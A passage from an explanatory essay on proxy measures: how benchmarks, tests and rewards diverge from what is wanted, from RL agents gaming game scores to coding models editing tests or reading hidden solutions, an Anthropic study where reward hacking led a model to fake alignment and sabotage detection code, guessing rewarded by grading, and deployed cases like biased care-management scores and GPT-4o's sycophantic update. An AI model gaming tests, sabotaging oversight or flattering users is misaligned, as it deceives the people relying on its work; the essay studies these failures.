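Benchmarks for judgement have to use people's judgements as the answers. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one from 1,099 real research proposals to test whether models can spot unsound methods before anyone spends money on them. The labels come from existing reviews, and experts separately judged 327 of the proposals. Like *TASTE*, this benchmark measures agreement with experts as a proxy for being right, so a model would lose marks for noticing something the reviewers had missed.

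The opposite bias could make AI look better at uncheckable work than it is. Bowkis and colleagues describe a failure in which automated research looks compelling but contains critical errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, so everyone becomes confident in a wrong result. The same could happen on a small scale whenever a worker rates a model's memo as good enough to send. Human ratings can show that people accept AI's work, but they don't establish that the work is good when its flaws would take years to appear.

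Mertens and colleagues sampled tasks from the economy, which removes part of the selection problem, since O\*NET lists tasks because people do them at work. Some selection remains because they first used GPT-4 to exclude tasks where a language model seemed unlikely to cut the time needed by at least 10%.

### What happened to jobs

Employment records don't depend on benchmarks, but they are only very indirect evidence of capability. In the most famous forecast, published in 2017, Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. They put 47% of American jobs at high risk, meaning a probability above 70%. They treated perception and manipulation, creative intelligence and social intelligence as the obstacles to automation, and did not score codifiability itself.

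In a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Broady and colleagues compared those probabilities with how American employment changed between 2019 and 2024. They looked at 70 occupations from lists of the jobs where AI chatbots are most and least applicable.

| Risk according to Frey and Osborne | Occupations | Average change in employment | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3% | −51% to +131% |
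| Moderate | 18 | −6% | −45% to +29% |
| Low | 16 | +8% | −16% to +55% |

The low-risk group did best, as the forecast implied. The order of the other two is less meaningful than it looks, because the high-risk group includes fashion and other models, whose numbers rose by 131%. Without them, its average would be about −6%, like the other group's. The averages also weight every occupation equally, regardless of size, and the period includes the pandemic. Broady and colleagues say their figures do not prove that automation caused any of the changes. Wages rose by more than 20% in all three groups.

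Their second comparison found that occupations where AI was more applicable did not lose more jobs between 2019 and 2024. It used scores of how well AI helps with the activities in each occupation, which Microsoft researchers derived from 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot. Employment grew by 4% in the jobs where AI was most applicable and fell by about 1% in those where it was least applicable.

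A few occupations appear both in the Chicago figures and at the extremes of the RL Feasibility Index. Proofreaders and statistical assistants, both in the index's top ten, declined by 33% and 40%. Of four occupations that score zero, dishwashers and housekeeping cleaners each declined by 8%, floor sanders declined by 16%, and cement masons grew by 5%. This pattern fits the index, but six occupations are far too few to establish it. Much of the decline may also have happened before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, in which case older software or other causes would explain it better than reinforcement learning.

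Call centres are the example people raise most often. In the Chicago figures, which end in 2024, employment fell by 51% among telemarketers and 47% among switchboard operators, but only 7% among customer service representatives, a much larger occupation. In February 2026, the clothing company H&M announced plans to lay off 181 workers at a customer service call centre in Chicago, but Broady and colleagues point out that the announcement did not mention AI.

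Even job losses caused by AI would be weak evidence about codifiability. A company can easily count how many chatbot calls end without a transfer to a human agent, but that count includes customers who gave up. If companies cut staff based on this count, jobs could disappear even if the chatbots solved fewer problems than people did.

Connecting these jobs to codifiability would require comparing the tasks within them. Resetting a password has an exact check, since the customer either gets in or does not, while calming a customer whose luggage is lost has no such check. If companies successfully handed the first kind of call to AI well before the second, at similar wages and call volumes, that would be much better evidence than total employment in these jobs.

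## Models that satisfy the test but miss the purpose

An agent can score well in a computer game without playing it as intended, even though an exact score makes the task look easy to codify. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's points as its reward. They wanted the boat to finish ahead of the others and assumed that the points would reflect this. But the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average the agent scored 20% higher than human players. The researchers had to watch it play to see that it wasn't racing, because the score didn't reveal this.

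*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells this story along with 25 others, most of them new first-hand accounts from the researchers involved. In one, an agent playing the 1987 dungeon game NetHack had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The program counted the task as done when the Oracle's symbol appeared next to the agent. The researchers used a language model to build a reward model for progress in the game, then trained the agent on it. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts, far more than they expected.

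The researchers examined the agent's games and found that it stayed on the first level. It hunted for a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which in NetHack causes hallucinations. Every monster's appearance then kept changing at random, and often one next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, which passed the check. Earlier, weaker algorithms had never found this flaw. The researchers suspect that this agent found it because the language model's guidance led it to explore more of the game's rare mechanics.

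Pourcel and colleagues used two language models to build a varied collection of programming puzzles. The first model wrote puzzles with solutions, a program verified that each solution worked, and the second model labelled the skills each puzzle required. The proxy for variety was the number of skill combinations the labels covered. In an experiment that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments to its code that described the puzzle as needing advanced skills, even when the code was simple and unrelated to those skills. The second model copied these descriptions into its labels, so the collection appeared to fill up with sophisticated puzzles. The researchers fixed this by removing the comments from the code before showing it to the second model.

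Researchers share stories like these because they are surprising, so a collection of them can't show how often such failures happen. The best measurements of their frequency come from programming.

### Exploits, narrow solutions and bad tests

Suppose someone asks for a function that reports whether a year is a leap year, and tests it on 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that just stores the three expected answers passes. So does one that only checks whether the year is divisible by four. That program will get 2100 wrong, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The first program exploits the test, while the second is a real attempt at the task that fails to generalise. If the tests also listed 1900 as a leap year by mistake, a correct program would fail and the one that checks only for divisibility by four would pass.

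Adding 2100 to the tests would expose both faulty programs. A developer who wrote the division rule in good faith could then correct it, but a system that exploits the tests it can see might store a fourth answer instead. The mistake about 1900 is in the test itself, so improving the program won't help until someone corrects the test. If developers train a system on the uncorrected test, they will reward the wrong rule over the right one.

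### What maintainers would accept

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, contains 500 problems from open-source projects. An AI agent gets a description of the problem and a copy of the code, then writes a change, and an automated grader runs tests on it. In a real project, the developers in charge, called maintainers, decide whether a change goes into the shared code.

METR (2026) compared these two standards. Four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the automated grader. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and covered 95 of the 500 problems. Without knowing who or what had written each change, the maintainers said whether they would merge it into the project's main code or ask for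 revisions.

Maintainers can disagree even about good code, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had already merged. They accepted 68%, and METR reports merge rates as a share of this baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. On this scale, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points higher with the automated grader than with the maintainers. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

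Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of problems and satisfied a maintainer on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The baseline comes from only 47 changes, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. That would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points, which is large even at the low end. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

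Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't properly fix the problem, broke other code, or was badly written, for example verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. They accepted changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet much more often than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also wrote more changes that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. Claude 4 Opus got hardly any more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected changes passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker in this respect than the Anthropic models.

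Better tests could catch a code change that passes the existing tests without fixing the problem. Poor code quality is harder to catch this way because tests check only what the program does.

The study has important limits. Its agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and each had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. METR doesn't claim the models couldn't write acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI-written changes.

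It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The Decoder reports that the estimate for Claude 4.5 Sonnet was about 50 minutes when the automated grader judged success and 8 minutes when the maintainers did. Both figures rely on extrapolation, because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

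### Newer models and stricter criteria

Models can get better at solving coding problems without consistently improving on measures of code quality. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer models from two families on 300 coding problems. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133, compared with 108 for Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek V3.2 also solved 133, compared with 79 for DeepSeek R1. Two programs that scan code for faults and poor structure found no consistent improvement in the solutions to problems that both models in a family had solved. These scanners are proxies too, and one of them found no difference on most problems, so they may miss things that a maintainer would notice.

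Maintainers can also write down what they would reject. More than twenty did so for problems in their own projects to create the benchmark FrontierCode (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Their criteria form a weighted rubric, and a solution that fails any essential criterion, called a blocker, scores zero.

One task requires a single function to handle every warning that a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same message either way, so a test of the output can't detect the difference. But if a developer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of this one would go there. The solution therefore fails the maintainer's criteria.

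Claude Opus 4.8 was the best model in June 2026, with 34.3% on the hundred hardest tasks and 13.4% on the fifty hardest. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on this version and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. A perfect solution scores 100%, so Opus 5.5 must have cleared every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts. It had scored 54.6% on the previous version. Although maintainers wrote the benchmark, it still needed protection against exploits. The previous version gave zero to runs that looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

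*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) used similar blockers for 100 tasks written by practising engineers. With partial credit, Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs.

These results suggest that newer models can meet maintainers' written criteria on a substantial share of difficult tasks. They aren't directly comparable with METR's merge rates because the tasks are different and deliberately hard, and graders applied criteria that people had written beforehand. Cognition also sells its own coding agent. Writing the criteria took a long time. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, so the first 150 took over 6,000 hours.

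### Tests that reject correct work

Flawed tests can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI had considered SWE-bench Verified flawed and recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. In eight months, the leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too and published the results in 2026.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two reviews of 286 benchmark tasks that an automated filter had flagged as suspicious. In the first, AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers separately reviewed each one and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

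Some tests rejected working solutions for lacking details that the instructions didn't specify. Some instructions left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced, or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little and could pass an incomplete solution, which the engineers thought was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. OpenAI says developers often write tests to validate one particular change, not to accept every correct solution.

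The 80.3% pass rate is surprising given these flaws. By the engineers' count, about 25% of tasks had a main problem other than weak tests, such as an unstated requirement or misleading instructions. A model that solved all the remaining tasks and none of these would score only about 75%, so the leading model must have passed some of them. It may have worked out the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or it may have seen the original solutions during training, since the tasks come from the history of real projects. Passing an unfair test can therefore be a reason to suspect that the model had already seen the solution.

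Stricter tests can catch more bad solutions but also reject more good ones. SWE-ABS, a strengthened version of SWE-bench Verified's tests, rejects 19.78% of the changes that the original tests accept from the top 30 agents. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, rechecked 60 changes that these stronger tests had rejected and 30 that they had accepted. They reclassified eight of the rejected changes as correct. In seven of those cases, the test required an arbitrary detail, such as a function name or the wording of a message, and in the eighth, the test was broken. They also found that three of the accepted changes failed on inputs that no test covered.

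The study's main question was whether AI reviewers catch more bad code when they work harder. On low effort, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the code changes labelled as wrong, compared with 45% on high effort. But for 32 of the 55 changes labelled as wrong, the tests may have checked for things the problem descriptions didn't require. Without those 32, the evidence no longer supported a benefit from extra effort.

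### How often models exploit tests

Researchers can measure exploitation by giving models tasks that they can pass only by exploiting the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and report any contradiction.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks where one test expected a wrong result, and 54% of those where the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems where one test expected a wrong result, it passed only 2.9%. Claude models mostly edited the tests, although they were told not to, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

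The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models exploited the tests. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's exploitation rate fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with strict ones. This suggests that the models often treated passing the tests as what the user wanted. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help cut its rate from 54% to 9%, though this helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated exploitation, but the models then did worse on the original benchmark.

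*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measured a different exploit. It added a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks, and automatically recorded whether an agent accessed those files. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 34.5% of runs. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and an explicit ban on reading the folder reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro accessed the files in 47.7% of runs with no warning, 59.8% with the general instruction, and 16.3% with the explicit ban.

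Roth and colleagues count any access to these files as a hack, which seems too strict for the runs without a warning. In those runs, a notice in the folder described the files but did not forbid reading them. In one of them, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. The runs with a warning are better evidence of exploitation.

Different benchmarks for exploitation also give very different results. When Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on ImpossibleBench, the models exploited the tests in 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, the same models did so in at most 2%. A low rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave on another.

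### Side effects of learning to exploit tests

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to exploit tests can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to exploit tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable. The tasks were meant to teach the model to write working code, but the reward depended on passing the tests, and the model learned to exploit them.

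The researchers then tested the model in other situations and found that it had also begun to do things nobody had trained it to do. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Standard safety training made the model behave well in ordinary conversations, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Developers who checked only its conversations would have concluded that the training had solved the problem.

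A change to the training instructions worked better. When the researchers told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it still exploited them almost every time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Their explanation is that a model that exploits tests against its developers' wishes learns to associate this with other kinds of bad behaviour, and permission weakens the association. The experiment shows that reward hacking can have serious side effects, but not how common they are in normal training, because the researchers had supplied information about exploits and chosen vulnerable tasks.

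### Why grading can reward guessing

Models can also do well on a test by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability $p$ of guessing correctly, its expected score from guessing is

$$p\times 1+(1-p)\times 0=p$$

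If a test gives zero points for both wrong answers and "I don't know", guessing raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it can expect 64 points and 36 wrong answers, compared with 60 points and no wrong answers if it admits what it doesn't know.

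The same grading has the same effect in training. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, with one lucky guess, six wrong answers and one "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125. Under group relative policy optimisation, the lucky guess gets 0.875, while the wrong answers and the "I don't know" all get −0.125. Training then makes the lucky guess more likely and discourages the honest answer as much as the wrong ones.

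Kalai and colleagues suggest telling models that a wrong answer will cost points. If the penalty is $t/(1-t)$, the expected score from guessing is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so the expected score of the model in the example would be 60 + 4 − 36 = 28 points if it guessed and 60 if it didn't. With $t$ = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and guessing raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above 90%.

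OpenAI's announcement of the paper gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. A ranking by correct answers alone puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Grading doesn't explain all false answers. Kalai and colleagues also argue that models make factual errors even before this kind of training, because some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. They use grading to explain why later training may not remove the habit of guessing.

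The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this habit with a test called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses on the questions it can't answer correctly. In late October 2026, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

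These rates leave out the questions a model gets right, so a model with a higher rate can still give users fewer wrong answers. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gives about six wrong answers. One that answers 40 correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest gives about seven. The large differences between leading models suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce guessing, but they don't show how much of the guessing comes from the way developers grade answers.

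## Proxy failures in systems already in use

A flawed benchmark mostly misleads people who compare models. When an organisation deploys a system with a flawed proxy, the errors affect patients, job applicants or readers, most of whom never see the score.

### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes for patients with complex needs. These programmes pay for dedicated nurses and extra appointments, so places are limited, and software helps to choose who gets them. This kind of software scores about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used tools, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

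The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs. It used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme, and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

Cost was a reasonable choice of proxy. Insurers already record it, sicker patients cost more on average, and the programme was partly meant to save money. No single measure of health could easily replace it. Cost was also the industry standard, and the Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted costs.

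By that standard, the algorithm treated Black and White patients almost equally. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients with the same score were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and their blood tests and blood pressure readings were also worse.

The reason is that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Their care cost $1,801 less a year for the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors who treat Black patients differently.

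Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $12,000 next year and the other $10,200 because she has trouble getting to a clinic. If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $11,000, it will admit the first patient and leave out the second even when its predictions are perfect. Training on more data would make the programme repeat this mistake more consistently. Removing race from the inputs doesn't help either, and this algorithm already excluded race.

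To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients of both races at the threshold were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the most quoted result, but no working algorithm could be expected to match it, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm had to predict.

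A second experiment gives a better idea of what a new proxy could achieve. The researchers trained three algorithms in the same way, except that each learned to predict a different outcome, called its label. They then looked at the patients each algorithm scored at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black share of this group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
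|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. With the new label, the model also identified more illness but was worse at identifying expensive patients. The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, and probably biased in the same direction, since patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

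Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The 84% reduction comes from a trial and is not evidence that hospitals adopted the new label, since the paper describes a wider release as a goal.

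The case has since led to work on finding such errors elsewhere. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, the researchers offered free help to remove bias from other health algorithms. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the care-management example to study how the choice of input data matters when the label is a proxy. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for comparing possible labels and tests it on only 1,024 patients. In July 2026, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautioned that the original finding came from one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's national results partly address that objection but don't show how large the bias is in other companies' tools.

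### Amazon's hiring tool

In 2014, a team at Amazon began building software that gave job applicants one to five stars. Dastin (2018) reported the project for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five people familiar with it. The team wanted to find the strongest candidates but couldn't measure in advance how well an applicant would do the job, so it trained its models on patterns in the ten years of CVs Amazon had. Most of the CVs came from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018).

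By 2015, Amazon had realised that its automated hiring tool wasn't rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and candidates from certain women's colleges, according to Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union.

Recruiter calls Amazon's tool a trial project, and Rudner and Toner say it is unclear how far anyone used it in practice. There is no public measurement of its effect on hiring, so the case is good evidence that a model can learn a biased proxy, but not that Amazon's model kept anyone from being hired.

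Even the proxy is uncertain, because sources disagree about the training data. Rudner and Toner describe it as CVs of people Amazon had hired, while Recruiter describes it as CVs that people had submitted. The two kinds of data could lead to different errors. Suppose 90 of 100 past hires were men, and one in five of the women's CVs mentioned a women's club or college. Only two of the 100 CVs would contain the word "women's", so software that scored applicants by their resemblance to past hires could penalise the word even if Amazon had always hired fairly. Software trained to distinguish successful applicants from rejected ones would be less likely to penalise it unless Amazon had hired women less often than similar men.

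Amazon eventually shut the project down. Arab News' reprint of the Reuters report (2018) adds that the technology returned results almost at random. So the tool was probably bad at finding strong candidates of either sex, and its bias may not have been the only reason Amazon ended the project.

### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies usually choose posts by predicting how users will react. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet, repost it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Companies collect data on engagement constantly and at almost no cost, whereas few users answer questions about what they want to see. Engagement also keeps people on the site, where they see advertisements. Engagement may therefore be a fairly close proxy for what the company wants, even if it is a poor one for what users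 want.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how well Twitter's engagement-based ranking matches users' stated preferences in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets.

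The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
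| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the algorithm's average tweet angrier than about 68% of the recent ones, while a difference of 0.06 would put it above only 52% of them in how much users wanted it. Ranking by engagement was therefore slightly better than no ranking across all tweets, but it was worse for political tweets, where it favoured anger that users said they didn't want.

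The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because the ranking removed tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Stated preference may therefore be a poor proxy for healthy public debate. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side.

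These results cover a single point in time, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall. People may also say they want calm, worthy posts that they would actually find dull, which is one reason economists often trust behaviour more than surveys.

Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election are the main evidence on the other side, and they show that turning off engagement ranking can make some things worse. Researchers moved consenting users to chronological feeds, which reduced the time they spent on the platforms. IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users then saw more political and untrustworthy content, but less uncivil content on Facebook. The change had no detectable effect on polarisation.

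Cunningham (2023) argues that the Meta experiments were too small to settle whether social media has contributed substantially to polarisation, though he sees other reasons to doubt that it has. Changing Facebook's ranking for six weeks altered hostility between the parties' supporters by less than 0.03 SD, compared with a national rise of 1.1 SD. An effect of 0.03 SD every six weeks would add up to 1.1 SD in under five years. Nobody has shown that effects accumulate this way, but a six-week experiment can't rule it out. It also can't capture what happens when writers change their posts to suit the algorithm.

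An experiment on X (formerly Twitter) suggests another reason why turning off a feed algorithm may have little effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

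The likely explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. Neither change significantly affected party loyalty or hostility between parties' supporters. Whether a shift in opinion is harmful depends on one's politics, but the experiment shows that a feed algorithm can change something its objective doesn't measure, and that turning the algorithm off may not reverse the change.

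*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) gives evidence on how this proxy goes wrong. The researchers asked 715 American users in autumn 2024 about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal freedom. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts these users followed. The researchers then compared each person's ranking of the values with how common each value was in those posts and how strongly the algorithm promoted it.

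People's values correlated positively (0.30) with the posts available from accounts they followed, but negatively (−0.15) with the posts the algorithm promoted. People had chosen accounts that broadly suited them, but the algorithm tended to promote the posts that suited them less. The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation was similar for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

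Replies may explain part of this. Users mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but Democrats' replies leaned slightly the other way, perhaps because people reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that ratio, if seven interactions in 100 were replies and the rest were likes, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight. Someone who argues with a post could then receive more like it, and argue with those too. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether this loop has a causal effect, and they have individual engagement data from only 149 people.

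Researchers are testing feeds based on what people say they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed built from an interview, 29% preferred the baseline and 23% had no preference. A feed built from a structured form that participants filled in themselves did no better than the baseline. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, also found stated preferences promising as a complement to engagement. Companies already use some survey answers in ranking, and Milli and colleagues cite an industry workshop that concluded this can improve user retention. But a company that earns money from attention has little reason to rely more on stated preferences if doing so reduces the time people spend on its platform.

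### A chatbot update that flattered users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

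OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update meant to make ChatGPT more helpful and intuitive. Training combined several reward signals, covering things like correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was sensible, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

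A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose someone describes a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.7 and thumbs-up 0.3, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.71 to 0.69. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to push the model toward flattery. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish its weights or measure how much each change contributed. It called its explanation an early assessment and said that changes to memory and fresher data may also have contributed.

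OpenAI tested the update before release, and the results looked good. Its standard evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests it used to decide on a launch specifically measured flattery. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users who tried the new model with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. The A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it shared much of the weakness of the new training signal. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the A/B test.

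Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when other results look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what OpenAI wants, but it takes longer to measure, and a user who has come to depend on praise might still report being satisfied.

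### Different errors need different repairs

| System | Proxy | Main source of error | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care management | Next year's spending | Wrong label | New label, tested in a trial |
| Amazon's hiring tool | Patterns in past CVs | Wrong label | Project ended |
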